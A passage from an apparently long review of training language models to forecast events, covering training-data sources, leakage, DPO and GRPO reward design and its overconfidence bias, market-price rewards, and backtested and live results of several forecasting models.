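The only usable questions are about events between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present, so each newer model with a later cutoff can be trained on fewer of the existing questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding older events that the model remembers poorly, as well as invented ones, to get more data.

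The cutoff can be uncertain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found no official cutoff date for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. When asked, the models gave inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The researchers trained on events from January 2024 to April 2025, when the developer released the weights, and tested on later events. Qwen3's original training data therefore could not have included the test answers, but it may have included the answers to some of the earliest training questions.

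Training questions should also come from before the test period. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) dated every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. Mantic's training and test periods overlap. According to the Thinking Machines post, its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. What the model learned about the second half of 2025 could have helped it on the test.

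### Where the questions come from

Prediction markets are the obvious source, and Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 questions from Polymarket. But people write these questions by hand, which limits the supply. Chandak and colleagues note that all the platforms have too many questions about US politics, and that Polymarket is also skewed towards cryptocurrency prices and Kalshi towards sports. Some questions can resolve early only as Yes, which causes a further bias. Turtel and colleagues excluded those with a later closing date from their test set, but they describe no such step for the training set, so their model may have learned to predict Yes too often.

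News articles provide many more questions. Chandak and colleagues had one model write three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, using the article as the source of the answer. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, mostly because the article did not clearly establish the answer. Further filtering left about 52,000 of the original 745,000. More than 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. When the researchers trained a model without removing these leaks, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

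Hindsight can also enter more subtly, through a question's wording. One question asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. Anyone who writes it from an article about the confirmation knows that one took place by that date, and the wording reveals this. The model then practises predicting who will be confirmed, but not whether anyone will be. This may be why training only on such questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The final training set included 2,000 of those as well.

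*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoids hindsight by generating each question only from news published before a chosen date. A separate model then looks for the outcome in later articles, and the researchers discard questions that it cannot resolve with high confidence. This probably removes more questions whose answer is No than Yes, since newspapers seldom report that an event, such as a takeover bid, hasn't happened. The separate model's mistakes also add some wrong answers to the training data.

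A single event can supply several questions if the model forecasts it on different dates. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events this way, and the model learned more than it did from one date per event. The extra tasks teach the model less than new events would, because one surprising outcome affects every forecast of that event.

### Copying the model's best answers

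Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of training, uses examples of good answers to make a model more likely to write similar ones. Detailed human reasoning is scarce, so Halawi and colleagues used the model's own. They varied the prompts and articles to generate eight answers per question, for a total of 73,632 answers, and kept those with a better Brier score than the human crowd. After a further filter, 13,253 remained, and they trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. They left the step-by-step instructions out of the training examples so that the model would learn to reason this way without them.

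Selecting answers by their outcomes encourages overconfidence. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 70% chance, and the model's answers are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, 80% and 90% beat the crowd. If it doesn't, 50% and 60% do. The honest 70% never makes the selection, and over many such events the average selected forecast is

0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 55% = 76%.

Halawi and colleagues took two precautions. They discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, which lowers the average in this example to 74%. They also averaged the remaining forecasts with the crowd's, which lowers it further to 72%.

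### Ranking pairs of forecasts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, had two small models write pairs of forecasts for Polymarket questions and ranked each pair by closeness to the outcome. If an event did not happen, for example, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. They also trained control versions on randomly ranked pairs. The models trained on the correct rankings forecast better than the controls, so they had learned from the outcomes and not just from the news in the prompts.

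A ranking doesn't show how much better one forecast is than the other. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% ranks above one of 80% four times out of five, although its expected Brier score is worse (0.20 against 0.16). Squaring two distances does not change which one is smaller, so the Brier score's heavier penalty for large errors does not affect the ranking, although Turtel and colleagues suggest that this penalty reduces overconfidence.

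Their results fit this concern. After training, one model had an excellent Brier score (below 0.05) on 33% of the test questions, up from 23%, and a very bad one (above 0.5) on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. Its forecasts had become more extreme, which improved its results on this test overall.

### Reinforcement learning, one step at a time

Reinforcement learning can take the size of each error into account. For a forecast p and an outcome y of 1 or 0, Turtel and colleagues set the reward to the negative Brier score:

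R = −(p − y)².

The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics. In its simplest form, one training step works like this:

1. The model reads a question and some news, and writes several separate answers, each ending in a probability.
2. The training program calculates the reward for each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward from each. The result is the answer's advantage.
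4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Subtracting the average reward removes the effect of luck that all the forecasts share. When an unlikely event happens, every forecast may get a low reward, but the highest-scoring one still has a positive advantage. The table shows a group of four forecasts for an event with a true chance of 70%.

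| Forecast | Advantage if Yes | Advantage if No | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.0175 |
| 60% | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.0125 |
| 70% | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.0225 |
| 90% | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.0175 |

When the honest forecast is 70%, training favours 90% over it if the event happens and 50% if it doesn't. The honest forecast scores better only on average, and its advantage is much smaller than the effect of luck on a single question. It takes about 80 comparable questions for the average difference in score between 70% and 90% to reach twice its standard error, and about 340 for the difference between 70% and 80%.

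Averaging works even though each election happens only once, because all the questions train the same weights. A habit such as doubting official deadlines affects many forecasts. If it improves them on average, the advantages add up and the luck mostly cancels out. Lee and colleagues point out that rare kinds of events are harder to learn because there are few similar ones.

Trainers cannot reduce the noise simply by reusing questions. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on each question only once, because it memorized individual outcomes on repeated passes. They also kept the questions in chronological order, though Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between chronological and random order.

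### How dividing by the spread teaches overconfidence

After subtracting the average, standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps updates similar in size from one question to the next. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes are uncertain.

Take an event with a true chance of 80% and a group of two forecasts, 80% and 100%.

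| | If Yes | If No | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Reward for 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| Advantage of 100%, average subtracted | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation of the group | 0.02 | 0.18 | – |
| Advantage of 100% after division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Subtracting only the average gives the 100% forecast an expected advantage of 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.18 = −0.02, so training correctly discourages it. After the division, its expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6, so training encourages it. The division makes the small, frequent gain the same size as the large, rare loss. In a group of two, only the ranking of the forecasts then matters, as in DPO. Larger groups keep more information about the distances between forecasts, but the bias remains. In the earlier group of four, the 90% forecast would have the highest average advantage after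 the division.

For large groups, Ye and colleagues derive the probability that training aims at instead of the true one. For a yes-or-no question, leaving out a small constant, their result is

target odds = true odds × σ(No) / σ(Yes),

where σ(No) and σ(Yes) are the standard deviations of the rewards under each outcome. With the figures in the table, the true odds of 4 become 4 × 0.18 / 0.02 = 36, which corresponds to a probability of 97%. As the model's forecasts rise, the ratio of the two standard deviations grows, and the target moves still higher.

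In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, standard GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and 0.04 without it. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that share would miss the problem.

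Ye and colleagues found the same overconfidence on real forecasting questions, with both Brier and logarithmic rewards. They also show that the division can make forecasts too cautious or shift probability to the wrong outcome when a question has three or more possible outcomes. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100% after standard GRPO, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. Chandak and colleagues and Mantic also leave the division out.

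### Outcomes or market prices?

Trainers can avoid the noise of single outcomes by replacing y in the reward formula with a market price. The forecast closest to the price then always gets the highest reward. If the price in the earlier example is 70%, the advantages from a single question equal the averages in the last column of that table. Trainers can also use markets that are still open, without waiting for outcomes.

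In the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) argues that prices work better than outcomes. Levy first ran a simulation with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the answer. In the other, Levy treated the answer as a percentage probability and randomly replaced it with 0 or 100 on that basis, as if an event had resolved. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of the answers right in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for using the correct format got about 67.5%, so the model had learned nothing useful from the random outcomes.

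Levy then trained small models on the prices of 512 busy Polymarket markets, and their forecasts ended up closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. An attempt to train on the outcomes of real events failed, and the models ended up predicting 50% for every question.

This comparison puts training on outcomes at a disadvantage. A few hundred examples are not many for such a noisy signal, and Turtel and colleagues trained successfully on the outcomes of 10,000 questions. Levy also used standard GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the target is a fixed price, the division only rescales the advantages for each question, but when the target is a random outcome, it distorts them. In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledges that this weakens the outcome-based results. However, the distortion doesn't readily explain the forecasts of 50%, since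 it normally pushes forecasts towards the extremes.

A model trained on market prices learns the market's mistakes and gets no reward for correcting them. Metaculus's optimised prompt, which was chosen because its forecasts agreed with a crowd's, did no better than the usual prompt in a live tournament. Market prices also exist only for questions that people trade on. Training on prices suits a weak model, which can learn a lot from the market, but a system that already forecasts as well as the market needs to be trained on outcomes to improve further.

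### What else goes into the reward

Some researchers use the logarithmic score as the reward instead. A forecast of 99.9% that turns out wrong then earns −6.9, compared with about −1 under the Brier score. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because a few very large penalties can dominate an update under the logarithmic score. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained successfully with the logarithmic reward after limiting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Ye and colleagues note that the reward is no longer strictly proper for the most extreme probabilities under such a limit.

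The number of answers per question seems to matter less. Turtel and colleagues used four, Mantic used eight, and Levy tried 16 and 32 without a clear difference. A small group gives a rougher average but does not bias the forecasts. Forecasts usually differ at least slightly and so earn different rewards, whereas in mathematics all the answers in a small group may be wrong, which leaves nothing to compare.

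Trainers also have to decide what reward to give when the model gives no probability. A reward of zero would make not answering the best strategy, because Brier rewards are never positive. A reward of −0.25 would match the reward for answering 50%, so the model could skip difficult questions without penalty. Turtel and colleagues set the reward to −1, the same as for a completely wrong forecast.

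A similar problem arises when the model has to name an outcome and give the probability q that it is right. Chandak and colleagues first used a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 on average under this rule, and answering "Unknown" with no confidence scores zero. Their model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the expected score of the 5% guess to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the extra point does not depend on q, the model still does best by stating its confidence honestly.

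### Grading the reasoning

When the reward depends only on the final probability, the text before it can deteriorate. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, their model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. For a larger run with 100,000 additional generated questions, they penalized gibberish and missing explanations and allowed a bonus for good explanations, which made such failures less common.

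In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward without using the outcome. A second model grades the forecaster's searches, use of evidence, inferences, choice of probability and notes. Each of these has three criteria worth up to two points, and the reward is the share of points earned. Fabricated facts and other serious violations reduce the reward to −1. As with market prices, trainers don't have to wait for events to resolve.

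To justify this approach, Chai and colleagues examined 150 research runs on 30 Polymarket questions. Runs with reasoning errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as runs without them, which the researchers take as evidence that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. But the errors they looked for may simply do little harm to forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to tell. Better support comes from the trained models, which scored better on two sets of questions than the supervised model they started from. Still, a grader that isn't given outcomes cannot directly detect when a model's careful reasoning regularly leads to overconfident forecasts.

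## How much does training on resolved questions improve forecasts?

The simplest way to measure what training adds is to compare a model's forecasts before and after training, giving it the same research both times. In the main experiments so far, researchers gathered the news for each question in advance, so training could change only how the model turned that news into a probability. The models improved a good deal and caught up with much stronger general models. But they all started well behind the best models of the time, and almost all of the tests were backtests.

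### A small model against o1

In the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier, Turtel and colleagues trained an open-weight DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters (the model's weights, whose number roughly indicates its size). They trained some versions on 10,000 Polymarket questions and others on those plus 100,000 questions generated by a language model. They then tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, such as whether Southampton would win on 25 February 2025. The test questions came with news headlines from before the forecast date.

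| Forecaster | Brier score | Average calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The calibration gap is the average distance between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. ReMax is an alternative to GRPO that also avoids dividing by the spread of the rewards. Both trained models in the table learned from the larger set of questions.

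Both were clearly more accurate than the untrained model (p < 0.001), and the ReMax model closed about two fifths of the gap to the market price. Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required format, since a missing or unreadable forecast counted as 0.25.

The lead over o1 is less certain, and the result supports the claim that the small model matched o1 but not that it was better. The ReMax score combines seven runs, while o1's score apparently comes from one. The ReMax model's lead is only 0.012, and in the tests described earlier, averaging ten runs of one model improved the Brier score by 0.004 in one case and 0.010 in another. The GRPO model, apparently without averaging, led o1 by 0.010, but that difference was not statistically significant. It is also unclear whether o1 saw the headlines, since Turtel and colleagues say only that it received "the same question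 text".

The researchers also simulated bets of one share on every test question, with one cent added for fees and price movements. The two trained models earned $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, and o1 earned $39. Almost all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with a market price between 40% and 60%. But the untrained model also made money, even though its Brier score was 0.064 worse than the market's. Its forecasts may still have contained information that the market prices didn't reflect, but some of the quoted prices may also have been out of date. The profits are therefore weak evidence that training created an advantage over the market.

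Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which has also trained a larger forecasting model, Foresight-32B.

### Learning from the news

Chandak and colleagues created OpenForecaster by training an even smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on their 52,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The news questions are open-ended, so the model names an answer and gives the probability that it is right. The 302 test questions were also open-ended, covered events from May to August 2025, and came from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. For each question, the model received five short passages from articles published at least a month before the resolution date.

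On this test, OpenForecaster had a better probability score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size. OpenForecaster gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but slightly less often than the other large models, so its advantage came mainly from better calibration. On 86 questions from FutureX, a benchmark of upcoming events, it was the most accurate model by a wide margin. But on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the kind that forecasting tournaments mostly use, gpt-oss-120b was clearly better, even without forecasting training.

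What a model learns seems to depend on the type of question it trains on. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the score on open-ended validation questions from −0.009 to 0.086. Higher scores are better, and a model that assigns no confidence to any answer scores 0. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the score only to 0.004. The comparison is not quite even, because the yes-or-no questions went back five years and many of the outcomes may already have been in the model's training data.

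The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* was renamed *Curating the Future* for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and the new title reflects this finding. Training on a set of 30,000 questions that leaked their own answers made the model worse, but training on an equally large set without such leaks improved it. Training on 10,000 questions that passed all the filters produced a better model than either larger set. Adding more filtered questions still helped Llama-3.1-8B, an older model from Meta, which kept improving as Chandak and colleagues enlarged the set.

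Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with mixed results. They used a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771 on their main test. Training worsened the model's score on that test from 0.731 to 0.765 but improved its score on FutureX from 0.612 to 0.583. The intervals overlap on both tests, so neither change is certain. The model had to find its own evidence in these tests, and after training it searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Training a model only on evidence that others have collected may therefore weaken its own research.

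### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain should give a 40% chance of no rain. Chandak and colleagues tested whether OpenForecaster's forecasts followed ten logical rules like this one, using questions about events up to 2028 and without giving it any news. One of their measures is based on arbitrage, the risk-free profit a trader could make by betting against contradictory forecasts.

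After training, violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75% on this measure, and those of the rule that an event cannot be less likely than something that implies it fell by 67%. But violations of the simplest rule, for an event and its opposite, rose by 46%. The average improvement across all ten rules was 15% on this measure and 4% on a second. The paper's main text instead gives 44% and 19%, without explaining the difference. The lower figures match the detailed results, so training seems to have made the forecasts only slightly more consistent.

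After training, the model's stated confidence also matched its accuracy better on three sets of questions unlike those it had trained on: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The researchers ran these tests without giving the model news. A developer could use the improved calibration to reduce invented answers, for example by having the model reply "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

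### Mantic's experiment with research and without

Mantic's experiment, described in the Thinking Machines post, used a stronger starting model and a much better scaffold. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?" and tested it on 113 questions of the same form from Metaculus' tournament in the second quarter of 2025. It ran the experiment twice, once with the model using Mantic's research and scenario tool and once without either.

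| Metaculus baseline points | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without research and tools | below 36 | below 38.6 | about 3 |
| With research and tools | 38.6 | 45.8 | 7.2 |
| Gain from the scaffold | at least about 3 | more than 7.2 | |

Mantic found that training without the scaffold added 3 points, and that the model trained this way never reached the 38.6 points that the untrained model scored with the scaffold. The limits in the first row follow from these two findings. A developer who could use only training or only the scaffold would thus have done better with the scaffold.

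Training and the scaffold also reinforce each other, adding about 4 points more together than the sum of their separate gains. How much of the final score belongs to each therefore depends on which is added first. Training contributes 7.2 points if it comes after the scaffold. If it comes first, it contributes 3, and the scaffold accounts for the rest of the gain.

Training was less effective when Mantic removed both the research and the tool. One likely reason is that a model without news can learn little more than how often certain kinds of events happen. With the research, it can also learn how much weight to give a military build-up or a minister's promise. But because Mantic removed the two together, the experiment does not show which of them made training more effective.

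For each scenario, the tool has the model give a weight w and specify how the probability that the event has happened grows over time. The forecast for a deadline T is

P(event before T) = w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + …,

where F₁(T) is the probability that the event happens before T in the first scenario. One test question asked whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans for a stock market listing before 1 July 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model forecasts two months before the deadline. It gives a weight of 25% to a scenario in which Discord is nearly ready and has a 50% chance of announcing within two months, and 75% to one in which that chance is only 7%. The forecast is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.07 ≈ 18%. If the chances over four months are 75% and 13%, the same scenarios give about 29% for a deadline two months later. A later deadline can never get a lower probability,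 which a model that simply names a number for each date might get wrong.

### Did the trained model beat Gemini 3 Pro?

The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the test. The trained model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 points, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 69% to the actual outcome, up from 65%.

Mantic gives no confidence intervals. If two forecasters typically disagree by ten percentage points on uncertain questions, the difference between their average scores on 113 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. The 7.2-point gain is therefore probably real, but a marginal lead over Gemini 3 Pro could easily be luck.

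Other features of the test may have favoured the trained model. Its training questions overlap with the test period, while the general models' knowledge ends before it. Mantic also chose this tournament over a more recent one because it considered the newer questions lower in quality, partly for separating strong and weak forecasters less well. Choosing questions this way is reasonable because it makes the test more sensitive, but the gain may be smaller on typical questions.

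### Why the trained model takes 40% of the best ensemble

The trained model supplied two of the five forecasts in the best team described earlier because it was about as accurate as the other models but made different mistakes. Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, while adding the trained model to the mixture gained about 2.7 points. This benefit does not depend on whether the trained model is slightly better or worse than Gemini 3 Pro, so it may be more useful to someone building a forecasting system than the comparison between those two models.

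Still, the 40% share overstates how much the team depends on the trained model. The best team without it scored only about 0.6 points lower, because Grok 4 also makes different mistakes from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The trained model may also differ partly because it has learned that most events of this kind do not happen, and so gives lower probabilities than the others on nearly every question. In that case, averaging would partly correct a bias in the other models, which simple recalibration might do as well.

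### How much of the gain is calibration?

The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters because recalibration takes almost no effort, while discrimination is harder to improve. None of these experiments separates the two in its main result, but the published figures allow rough estimates.

In Turtel and colleagues' test, training with GRPO reduced the average calibration gap from 0.089 to 0.054. The Brier score includes the square of this gap. If the gap was about the same size for all forecasts, the calibration part of the score fell from 0.089² to 0.054², or by about 0.005, which is about a fifth of the total improvement of 0.023. If the errors were concentrated in half of the forecasts, the share would be about two fifths. By either estimate, most of the gain was in discrimination. Some of that gain may come only from steadier forecasts, since a model whose answers vary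 less from run to run gets part of the benefit of averaging.

Calibration played a larger part in Chandak and colleagues' experiment with 20,000 open-ended questions. Before training, the model named the right answer 19.3% of the time. Under their scoring rule, a model that is right with probability p and always states p as its confidence scores p² on average. The untrained model would have scored 0.037 instead of −0.009 if it had stated 19.3% confidence in every answer. That would account for about half of the improvement to 0.086. Accuracy rose only to 22.4%, which adds little, so most of the remaining gain came from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

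A good deal of Mantic's improvement could also come from better calibration, because the training questions had the same form as the test questions and most such questions resolve No. Comparing the trained model with a recalibrated version of the untrained one would show how much, but Mantic does not report that comparison.

There is some evidence that a separate correction can replace training on resolved questions. Xu and colleagues describe a calibrator that reads text and adjusts finished forecasts, and say that it outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting. Because it reads text, it can adjust forecasts differently for different kinds of questions, which Platt scaling cannot do. Training also does not reliably improve calibration. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, warn that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule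 should produce calibrated forecasts in principle but makes calibration worse in practice. One known cause of such problems is that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards.

### Weak models have more to gain

All of these models had plenty of room to improve. Turtel and colleagues' model began with a score of 0.215, not far from the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Mantic's model started below every frontier model in the comparison. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 25 percentage points, an unusually large gain. That model started from a low level and, unlike Qwen3, had not already been trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

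A frontier model may therefore gain less. It may already do some of what a weaker model learns from forecasting questions, such as answering in the right form or allowing for how rarely things change. Mantic plans to train larger models with higher initial scores, such as Kimi K2.5. A 7-point gain in those models would be much stronger evidence that training can improve on the best general models as well as catch up with them.

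### A rare live test

Most of this evidence comes from backtests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, most claims that bots equal the best humans rested on backtest results that nobody had reliably reproduced in large live tests by May of that year. Xu and colleagues note that OpenForecaster has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real-money bets. Mantic's successes in the Metaculus Cup up to autumn 2025 do not show that training helps, because it used models that had not been trained to forecast.

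One small live test gave a disappointing result. In *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting*, a developer describes using OpenAI's training service to fine-tune o4-mini on 979 examples from 344 questions. This cost $1,670 and took about 35 hours of work. The fine-tuned model then competed in a Metaculus tournament in October 2025 against Metaculus' own bots, which used o4-mini without the fine-tuning.

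| Average baseline points | Trained o4-mini | Untrained o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 26 yes-or-no questions | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| 9 numerical questions | 14.59 | 9.25 |
| All 35 questions | 3.23 | 4.16 |

There were too few questions for the overall difference to mean much. The two bots also had different scaffolds. The trained model worked in a complicated system of several research teams, while the untrained one made five forecasts from the same research and took the median. Training may have improved the forecasts while the scaffold made them worse, or the reverse.

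One question asked whether the Metaculus crowd's forecast on a change to US tax credits would rise above 5.7% within about two weeks. The trained model found several law firms that described the change as already enacted, and gave a probability of 74%. The untrained model gave 15% because the crowd was unlikely to move much in so short a time, and it was right. The developer had rewarded the trained model partly for reasoning from evidence, and concluded that it had learned to trust authoritative sources but not to recognize when they don't answer the question.

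## What changes when the model is trained to do its own research?

Training on research gathered beforehand, as in Mantic's experiment, can teach a model to judge that research better, but not to add to it. If the research on a takeover bid leaves out a regulator's objection, better reasoning won't recover it.

Ye and colleagues, who built the AlphaBet system mentioned earlier, express this limit as a sum. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, a forecaster's avoidable error, averaged over many questions, is the average of

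(q − h)² + (h − p)².

A model's forecast can differ from the probability that everything published by the forecast date would justify, either because the model hasn't read all the relevant evidence or because it misjudges what it has read. When the research is fixed, training can reduce only the errors of judgment. When the model searches during training, the reward also depends on what evidence it finds.

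### Levy's plateau

Levy seems to have run into this limit in an Oxford thesis. Levy trained small models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on Polymarket prices and gave them only a few paragraphs of summarized news on each question. On the thesis's measure of agreement, where higher is better, the smallest model started at −1.66 and the other two at about −1. After training, all three averaged between −0.42 and −0.31, and the largest had no advantage. Levy concluded that the summaries had become the main limit on performance.

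The plateau alone is weak evidence for Levy's explanation, because a perfect copy of the price would not score zero on this measure. For a market at 10%, the best possible score is −0.33, so the models may have been approaching the maximum. A second experiment provides better evidence. With longer summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the small trained models did, which suggests that the short summaries had limited its performance.

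The models also had no way to check whether a summary was correct. One question was whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. According to the summary, which was wrong, strikes on the day of the ceasefire had already settled the question as Yes. A trained model answered 100%, while the market was at 0.6%.

### Building a searchable past

To train a model on known outcomes while it does its own research, developers need tools that return only what a forecaster could have seen on the forecast date. This is fairly easy with Wikipedia, which keeps old versions of its articles, and with share prices, which a program can cut off at any date. News is harder because publishers edit pages after publication.

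*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 18.8 million dated news articles with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. A model forecasts each event on several dates, and it can search the archive, open articles and run code. The software removes articles dated after the forecast date before it ranks the search results, and it checks the date again when the model opens an article. Article dates come from the page's own data or, for 13% of articles, from the day a crawler collected the page.

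A page that someone has edited without changing its date can still reveal the outcome. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 read the 15 most relevant articles on each event and dropped the event if those articles revealed the outcome. A model that writes its own queries could still find a leak outside those 15. In *Hindcast* (2026), which uses an archive of online discussions, the search software also enforces the date limit, so the test does not rely on the model to follow it.

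All 12 models tested made better forecasts when they did research in the Forecast-Dojo archive. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved its Brier score from 0.650 without tools to 0.554 with them. This is the multi-outcome Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, and assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes would score 0.771 on these questions. The market scored 0.498, though traders could use sources that the archive lacks.

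The live training in *FutureWorld* needs no archive because its models search the current web and forecast events due the next day. Three small models improved over eight days. But the method leaves out slow-moving events, and the software discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve their outcomes on time. The models could also look up prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to find the market price.

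### Levy's second attempt

In Levy's thesis experiment, where forecasts collapsed to 50%, the models could already search the past by reading old versions of Wikipedia articles. In 2026 Levy tried again with DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger open-weight model, and more tools, including news search, old copies of web pages from the Wayback Machine, and financial and Google Trends data cut off at the forecast date. This time the reward came from real outcomes, and Levy left out the division by the standard deviation that distorts GRPO.

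Levy spent about $5,000 on training and found that a model trained with as few as three tool calls per question could make good use of ten when tested. Training on shorter research runs saved a lot of money, because the cost of training grows with the square of a run's length.

On 100 resolved questions from Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, the trained model clearly beat much larger closed models. By the formula given earlier, a test of that size can't reliably detect Brier differences smaller than about 0.03 to 0.06. Some of the progress during the project also came from Levy's improvements to the model's tools, which at first included only Wikipedia.

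In March 2026 one version of the model competed in live Metaculus contests and won a few hundred dollars. The test was small, but it suggests that a model trained on an artificial past can forecast events that haven't happened yet. However, Levy judged that the best systems were still those that used heavy research scaffolds and averaged forecasts from several models.

### Did a small model beat Claude Opus 4.5?

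In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 that resolved later. The model is open-weight and uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. For each question, it could make up to three web searches, read pages and old Wikipedia articles, and retrieve economic data.

Three filters guarded against leaks. The first blocked prediction market sites, the second removed material dated after the forecast, and the third used a small Claude model to judge each remaining result.

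The reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model gave no forecast. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, so the model could always earn more by answering, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Its average calibration gap fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

After training, the model attempted 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, because the trained model repeated fewer searches after getting empty results. But the untrained model's average was above the limit of three, so part of the drop came from the model no longer attempting searches that could not succeed.

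The trained model outperformed every frontier model tested. The table shows Brier scores, with missing forecasts scored as 0.25. Uncertain questions are those with a market price between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
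| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini models | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |

Confirming the lead of 0.002 over Opus 4.5 would take more than 8,000 questions, even if the two models' forecasts rarely differed by much. Neither model did better than answering 50% every time, and on the uncertain questions, where the researchers emphasise that the trained model's lead is widest, every model did worse. Opus 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Opus 4.6 had come out in February 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May.

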